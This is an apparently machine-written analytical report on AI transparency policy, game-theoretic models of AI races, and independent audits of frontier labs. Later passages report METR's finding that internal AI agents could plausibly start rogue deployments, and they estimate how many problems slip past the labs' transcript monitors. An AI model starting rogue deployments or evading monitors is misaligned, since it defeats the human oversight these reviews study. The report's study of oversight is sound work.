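That is too confident, because a hidden loyalty can come from training data, and one author has acknowledged that most of the data would be in the opaque database. AIs could inspect data that no human may see, but people would then have to trust those AIs. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* went further, saying that if he had to audit a model today, he would rather have its weights than its code and data. Several of the best methods for detecting misbehaviour need only the weights. His case will probably get stronger as developers do more of their training by trial and error,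 since the code for such training reveals little about the habits a model picks up. Auditors could run experiments on the campus, but they could not copy the model and examine it freely elsewhere, as they can with Kimi.

Openness may also discourage some safety research. The paper raises the risk of "safety theatre", in which a company avoids studying its models' misbehaviour because it could no longer hide the results. Charnock and colleagues raised a similar worry about companies that report on themselves. The problem is less serious under total research transparency, because an outsider can rent the computing power and do the study that the company avoided.

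Information still helps only if someone acts on it in time. One commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about some new training data. Academics notice that its model is more capable than expected and write to the American AI agency, which has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency makes progress, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and thought governments should focus on controlling chips and chip factories instead.

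### Commercial and political objections

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A, and its authors answered each of them. Krier argues that mandatory disclosure would weaken property rights and leave companies with less reason to invent new algorithms. The authors reply that the weaker incentive is intended. They want fewer new algorithms because an algorithm cannot be forgotten once someone has found it and is likely to leak to covert projects.

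The reply works only for a reader who shares their fear of superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Buterin welcomed the plan's openness but wrote that he would side with its critics if AI were to remain a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if superintelligence were coming in 2030. He did not know which to expect.

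Krier also cites Epoch AI's observation that algorithms have become less important relative to compute since about 2018, and concludes that the public would gain less from seeing them. If so, covert projects would also gain less from published algorithms, which weakens the case against publication as much as the case for it.

He thinks it misleading to present the plan as friendly to open source when it would ban new advanced open-weight models. The authors answer that the main benefit of open source is that people can check how a product works, and that code is easier to check than weights. They add that weights are easier to abuse. Training a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes much less compute than training a new model from published code.

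Existing open-weight models complicate this answer. A treaty cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, and those people could improve the model with methods that frontier developers would have to publish. One commenter raised this danger in July. The danger would be greatest with techniques that need little compute, which limits on chips also do least to control.

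Krier's most serious worry is that the plan would strengthen governments. He points out that states committed the horrors of the past more often than companies did, and that equipment for monitoring data centres could be used for repression. The plan's proponents answer that the American government can already look into data centres, and that a president can already block a model's release through export controls. Publication, they argue, would let everyone else see what the government sees. One reader objected that using such powers uses up a government's political capital and that courts may stop it, so a permanent monitoring system would still add to its power.

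The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI but makes a similar objection to monitoring users. According to Plan A, almost all work will eventually involve AI, so whoever can read the traffic of inference data centres can read nearly everything. The plan would reserve computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for conversations that leave no record, and 100 million for those with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy. Another 100 billion, more than 99.8% of the total, would have no such guarantee. A co-author of Plan A replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open weights.

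This last objection concerns the treaty's monitoring of customers, which a government could limit while still publishing all research. But the two are politically connected, because the authors rely on publication to keep the monitors honest. Krier doubts that this would work in China. He quotes the scenario's line "The public can see what regulators are doing and why" and asks whether the authors know how the Chinese state works. Their reply explains why China might want a deal, but not why its regulators would start working in public.

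Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, objected more generally that it was an optimistic forecast and that he found it hard to tell its recommendations from the parts included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. The distinction matters here because the benefits of total research transparency depend on governments responding wisely, which publication does not guarantee.

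Plan A anticipates opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch. Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order" because powerful companies would have to give up very valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. Larsen has written that the deal could work with filtered rather than total research transparency. That flexibility makes the plan easier to adopt, but by the plan's own reasoning, filtered transparency would bring back much of the incentive to race.

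### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that if Plan A failed, AI could improve much faster than it would have done without any deal, because countries would have kept building data centres during the slowdown. He compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, quotes his warning and answers that speed may matter less than how much people have learned about alignment by then. Another proposed safeguard would let each country destroy the other's compute if the deal failed, so that neither could use it.

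Davidson's argument is about compute, but total research transparency would make the same situation worse. When the deal ended, every company and government would have nearly the same algorithms, and anyone with enough chips could join the race. A careful developer would have neither the lead that Bostrom wanted it to keep nor a treaty making its rivals wait. Filtered transparency would help only a little if, as estimated, 47% of algorithmic progress would leak anyway.

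The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* calls this transparency a great goal "provided that covert projects can be suppressed". The goal also depends on the deal lasting, at least until safety research makes up for the lost lead. A government could reduce the risk by starting with filtered transparency and publishing more as it gained confidence in the treaty. But it would then have to write its first, and perhaps most important, rules with the small circle of experts that the authors distrust.

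## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Based on a formal model, Bostrom worried that announcing a capability could make a race more dangerous even if it gave rivals no technical help. Whether knowing a rival's progress adds danger depends on how much the competitors mind losing to each other and how surely a small lead wins the race. In more recent models, a developer can respond to what it sees a rival doing, which gives visibility a benefit that the original model could not show.

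### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

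The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works, whatever precautions the losers took. At a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

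The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. That rarely changes which team wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it usually can if they range from 0 to 0.1.

For each of three cases, Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, each knows every team's. The researchers thought the first case was close to the situation at the time, because research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

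### A game with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, and any capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If nobody knows anything, both teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each time this turns a loss into a win, the team gains *s* times its enmity. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × enmity = 1/2. At enmity 1, both teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. At enmity 0.5, they choose complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster.

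If each team knows its own capability, *x*, a strong team can choose more safety because it expects to win. Suppose both teams set their safety at a fixed fraction, *k*, of their capability. Their scores are (1 − *k*)*x*, which are closer together than their capabilities, so cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by 0.01/(1 − *k*). The team would have won anyway with probability *x*. Gain and loss now balance when enmity × *k* = 1 − *k*, so a team's safety level is its capability divided by (1 + enmity). The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages 2/3. At enmity 1, the winner's safety level therefore averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 2/3. At enmity 0.5, the average is 4/9, and the chance of disaster is 5/9.

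If both teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the other team to overtake it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. If it loses, it gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

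In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 1/3, so at enmity 1 the chance of disaster is again 2/3. At enmity 0.5, the leader is completely safe whenever it is at least 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. For a smaller lead *d*, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2*d*. Leads have probability density 2(1 − *d*), so the overall chance of disaster is the integral of (1 − 2*d*) × 2(1 − *d*) from 0 to 0.5, which is 5/12.

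The table gives these results as percentages, along with two variations calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
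| Five teams, enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why public information can be safer

When teams can see each other's capabilities, close races become more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. If two teams at enmity 0.5 have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, and the stronger team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 because its rival might be nearly as good. If it could also see its rival's capability, it would choose complete safety. But if the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, seeing the rival's capability would cut the stronger team's safety level from 0.6 to 0.1.

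Lower enmity strengthens the case for public information because a smaller lead is then enough for complete safety. At enmity 1 the two effects cancel exactly if the maximum capability is at most 1. At enmity 0.5 the benefit in lopsided races is larger.

The comparison changes again when skill matters more. In the third row of the table, public information doubles the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If everything is public, the winner can be reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are, and that happens much more often. Even at enmity 0.5, public information is riskier once the maximum capability passes about 1.67, though the chance of disaster at that point is only 27% either way.

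The paper's abstract states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. This is too general, because a later section says that public information can be safer when enmity and the maximum capability are both low. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, but a company inevitably knows how good its own models are. The relevant comparison for deciding whether to disclose capabilities today is therefore between the last two columns of the table.

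The other rows suggest that the indirect effects of disclosure could be larger than the direct one. If an announcement attracted three more developers to a two-team race at enmity 0.5, the risk would rise from 56% to 67%, even though publicity alone would have lowered it to 42%. But Armstrong and his co-authors pointed out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If openness reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 67% to 42%.

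### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a millionth of a point wins for certain. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the model but replaced this rule with a logistic contest function, which turns a lead into a probability. If a state's performance (its capability minus its safety level) is *k*₁ and its rival's is *k*₂, its chance of winning is

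exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the result is a coin toss. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% of the time when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as under the old rule.

This change matters most when two states know they are evenly matched. Under the old rule, each could turn a tie into certain victory by cutting its safety very slightly. The other would then do the same, and they would end up with no safety. With the logistic function, a small cut to safety only slightly raises the chance of winning, so states cut safety only until the added risk outweighs that gain. From the model's payoffs, this happens at a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), capped at 1. At enmity 1, evenly matched states would choose a safety level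 of 0.25 if *m* is 8, 0.4 if *m* is 5, and 1, meaning no risk, if *m* is 2.

Disclosure still reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, but it leads states that learn they are close to cut corners on safety. This second effect is weaker when luck plays a larger role, because close rivals then gain less from cutting corners. Luck reduces corner-cutting less when a state doesn't know its rival's capability. A weak state in that position still cuts corners, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

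Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. With these values, the original formulas give almost exactly the same risk in both cases, just under 50%, so any difference comes from the luck they added. Public information is safer when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

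With a decisiveness of 6 and this example's average capability gap of 0.48, the leading state would win about 95% of the time if both states chose the same safety level. Public information is therefore safer in races where the underdog has a real chance, but not in every race that the leader could lose.

As in the first model, knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, and more enmity means more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's system, not just the winner's, could cause a disaster. Both sides then took fewer precautions, because each state's own precautions did less to protect it. That version seems closer to AI, since a company that comes second still has a powerful model.

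They suggest that disclosure is safer early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more dangerous near the end. Their example is the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing on nuclear fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and secrecy and spending increased sharply. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about publishing science.

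Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confident forecasts as a sign that it is high. But people can be confident about when a technology will arrive without knowing who will get it first. Two companies could both be sure that superintelligence was three years away, for example, and still have no idea whether a two-month lead would last.

### Missiles, satellites and a test with volunteers

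Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for their two effects in history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by announcing that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented the rush.

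Seeing a rival's progress can speed up a race. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, because his government underestimated Soviet progress. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built a handful of nuclear weapons in secret, and no neighbour raced to match it.

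These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate it but do not test it. The missile case also fits less well than it seems to, because a rival's boast misled American officials, whereas a state in the model may lack information but never receives a false report.

There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up volunteers, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

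Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% took about as many risks as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

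The first pattern suggests that seeing a rival cut corners leads players to do the same. The second casts doubt on the benefit of disclosure, which depends on a state that is far behind giving up rather than taking risks to catch up. But every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if those moves were hidden. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, while the formal models are about disasters that harm everyone.

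### Races in which rivals can respond

In both models above, each side chooses its safety level once. Neither side learns the other's choice in time to react, so neither can reward restraint or punish cheating. Two papers from 2026 model rivals who can react to each other, and both find that information can help them slow down.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced of the two technologies creates a risk of disaster while it keeps improving. Once both companies have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep their profits. Beyond a certain level of technology, each company would rather stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that level.

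Suppose instead that the news takes time to arrive. A company that stops then loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and it remains exposed to the disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop. If the delay is short, both companies go past the safe level by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

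In a simple version of the race, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay in seeing a rival's progress is longer than (λ − α + β)/(*r* × α). Here λ is the rate of disasters while anyone is racing, α is how fast a company's profits grow with its own progress, β is how fast they shrink with its rival's, and *r* is the rate at which companies discount the future. With their example values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time, or 15 years if the rates are yearly. Any serious monitoring would be faster than that, but the example assumes an extremely dangerous race, with about a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. If λ were 0.6, the limit would fall to seven years.

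Better monitoring can also make things worse. This can happen when each of two companies suspects that its rival would never stop. They could agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to carry on briefly until it had proof that the other had stopped. Slow news discourages this, because the company risks disaster while it waits. Faster news shortens the wait and so reduces the risk, and the agreement fails. If the news becomes faster still, a company is willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

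In the example, this happens only within a narrow range, when each company thinks there is between roughly a 7% and 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. At 8%, an agreed date works when the average delay is more than about 2.3 years. It fails at shorter delays, and a company becomes willing to stop first only when the delay is below about seven months. Different assumed values would change the range, so the example mainly shows that the effect is possible.

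The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows companies to slow down without stopping. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady pace and that disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of that research. The two companies can race at full speed or both keep to the pace of safety research. A company that goes faster gains a lead, but its rival will race too once it notices.

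Keeping models internal makes cheating more attractive, because the rival notices only when the company releases them. If safety research advances at half of full speed and companies release their models after six months, a company that cheats can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Kokotajlo estimated delays of three to nine months, which would give a lead of six weeks to four and a half months.

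How much it matters that companies see each other's progress quickly depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, companies race regardless of what they can see. If it is high enough, they can hold back even when they see each other's progress only after a long delay. In between, they can hold back only if the delay is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators such as METR. Evaluators who publish every quarter would still leave a delay of up to three months, plus the time it takes to write the report.

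Visibility makes restraint possible in this model but does not guarantee it. Whatever the delay, the model also has an equilibrium in which both companies race because each expects the other to.

### Warnings that reveal progress

Developers also choose what to disclose, and rivals can learn from that choice. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a company that has found a dangerous capability in its own model and can prove it. If the company publishes a warning, defenders can fix the weaknesses the model would exploit. But companies with more advanced models are more likely to make such discoveries, so the warning also gives a rival reason to think it is falling behind.

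Some evidence suggests that developers react to hints of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The most advanced developers lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they are the most likely to keep dangerous findings to themselves. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of these published warnings, but overall the warnings still slightly reduce the chance of an accident.

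Paying companies more to publish warnings can make accidents more likely. With a larger reward, 33% of the advanced developers and 50% of the others publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident is higher than if nobody could warn. A small reward can still be worthwhile when companies would otherwise have little reason to publish. If a company's only reward is a lower risk of accidents, its voluntary warnings always reduce that risk on balance, because an accident would hurt the company too and it would stay silent if a warning raised the risk.

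In the example, adding a confidential channel to defenders works better than public warnings alone. The rival speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings, and the reduction in accidents is more than six times as large, though still small at 0.16 percentage points. Ding chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that the rival never learns of a confidential report. Still, the result supports the case for telling some facts to governments and auditors before the public.

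News of progress can also discourage a rival. Ding notes that this would happen if the leader were too far ahead to catch, and cites other recent models in which companies announce breakthroughs to discourage their rivals.

### What the models leave out

Many people want disclosure mainly so that regulators can act on it, but none of the models that vary what rivals know includes a regulator who learns the same facts and steps in. Defenders in Ding's model act on warnings, but nobody can order a company to slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies policies including mergers, limits on resources and ways for companies to commit themselves. However, Fudenberg and Koh class its model with those in which developers make a single decision at the start, so it can't show how companies would respond to news along the way.

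Fudenberg and Koh's models also leave out binding agreements, such as contracts and treaties. Companies in these models hold back because they fear a disaster or expect a rival to respond. An agreement with inspections might allow restraint even where companies would otherwise notice a rival's cheating too late. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyzes when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, but leaves for future work the case where they are unsure how far ahead or behind they are.

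The models also assume that whatever a competitor learns is true. In the first two, public information means exact knowledge of each side's capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, a signal that a company has stopped is conclusive, and Ding rules out false warnings. But a real company could exaggerate its progress to attract investors or discourage rivals, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or understate it to avoid provoking a race. If rivals can't tell which it is doing, they may learn little from an announcement, so the results for public information apply only to disclosures that someone can check.

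Finally, in these models a rival can see how capable a competitor is without learning how it got there. In practice, news that a method works may be enough to make others try it, which would bring the competitors closer together, as Bostrom feared. In the two-team game at enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster was 42% with public information and 56% with private information. If disclosure also let the follower close half of the gap, the risk with public information would rise to 67%. Public information would lose its advantage once the follower could close about a third of the gap. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals about its capabilities therefore has to avoid teaching them much about its methods.

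## How much outsiders can learn about the leading companies

Information about AI companies has to be checked, although models of AI races mostly assume that whatever rivals learn about each other is true. Most of the people who want to check it work outside the companies. In 2026, independent evaluators got more access to the companies than before, and companies published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. Outsiders now know a fair amount about the leading companies, but much of it rests on evidence that only a few people have seen.

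### METR's risk report on four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as one of the group's three main lines of work, along with measuring what AI can do and how well automated monitors watch it. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* followed in May 2026. The report assessed the risk of losing control of models developed by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that helped METR negotiate the arrangement. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on that list.

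METR had to justify each question it asked, but its main conclusion was still uncomfortable for the participants. It concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without their developer's permission or oversight.

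No single company could have reached a conclusion about all four companies, since each sees only its own agents. But METR needed the companies' consent, and the report covered February and March, so its information was about two months old when the public read it.

### A verdict of low risk

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original. The update anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and an appendix explained how the two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see how the review had led to a better argument.

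The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), was more elaborate. It defended the safety of the company's models in eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed, so its safety case depended heavily on the claim that it did not. The report also included a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own model.

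In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

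Anthropic and METR thus agreed on the risk in July 2026, but for different reasons. The difference matters because good safeguards might also contain a stronger model, whereas a model's limited ability protects people only until the company trains a more capable one.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and could not have known it without METR, which could tell readers that the missing examples made the monitoring look weaker even though it could not show them.

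The review also had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the report's reasoning but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Anthropic deserves credit for this because the review was critical, but a company with a veto could still block a future review.

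### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

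METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

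When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An outsider with only public scores could have found the discrepancy but would have had little evidence to help explain it.

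METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the guess is right and Anthropic's true rate of progress is twice its old rate, then without AI's help the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company publicly described a large speed-up from AI that did "not yet" reach a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

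The public sentence was arguably true, because 1.97 is less than 2. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right, since a reader who saw "not yet" would have assumed the figure was some way below 2. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

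Pistillo and colleagues are referring to this assessment when they write that most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment to date was redacted. METR listed which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss, and found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what was hidden. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might well interpret the evidence differently, whereas readers would lose little by relying on METR's reading of clear evidence.

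Pistillo and colleagues point out that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped from the assessment partway through. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute, so the public may get figures that no outsider has verified.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the company. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day and asked for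 a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's reason explains why it would not publish the evidence, but as Byrne argued, it is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to someone who would keep it confidential. A parliamentary committee, however, has many members and little experience of guarding AI research. The company could instead let specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute, with whom it already works, read the evidence and advise the committee on whether it supports METR's conclusions.

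### The share of research that AI leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies measure how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. It published a snapshot of where it stood on all three, including several figures about its own research, and said it planned to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

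Anthropic used a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, to measure how much research AI does. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At the fifth, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results.

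In February 2026, AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The company had around 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time.

In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues call this process "Handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. They believe the companies have almost finished handing over the work and are quickly handing over the review. In their summary, they interpret the rise to 26% as a sign that AI is also increasingly making important decisions, such as safety assessments. The figure doesn't show that, because people still approve the results of work that AI leads. The body of the report acknowledges that people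 still make the consequential choices, such as whether to deploy a model.

In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction. Other AI research may be heading the same way.

The average can also hide large differences between research programmes. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, has four programmes of equal size and reports that AI leads 26% of the work. AI might lead about a quarter of the work in each programme, or all of it in one and almost none in the other three. The second case is more worrying because a model could be improving its successor in that one programme with very little human involvement, but Larkfield would report the same number in both cases.

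Outsiders can't compare companies this way either. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday, and it publishes how often agents succeed at various types of task, but it doesn't report automation levels. A large amount of AI work may also produce little progress. For its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they generated 130 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. People therefore can't oversee such work by reading it, but the number of tokens doesn't indicate how much the agents achieved.

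### One transcript in a million

Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for harmful or undesirable behaviour in transcripts of what its agents do. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarise them, and people read about 50.

Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. The share that people review is then:

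- 50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%, or one in a million
- 50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005%, or one in two million

The report's summary gives a much looser figure, less than 0.01%, which also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding records reached a human reviewer, 10 to 200 times Anthropic's rate. But the companies count different things, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

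A low review rate isn't necessarily dangerous. These figures cover only dedicated safety reviews, and engineers also see what agents do when reading code or using the results. If serious problems are rare, reading another 50 or even 5,000 transcripts at random wouldn't help much. Most of the protection has to come from the monitors and filters, so outsiders need to know how often these fail.

A problem gets through if the monitors miss it and nobody else notices, or if the monitors flag it but the filters or reviewers wrongly dismiss it. Let *m* be the share of problems that the monitors flag, *f* the share of flagged problems that then get a proper response, and *h* the share of unflagged problems that people notice in some other way. The share that gets through is

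*m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

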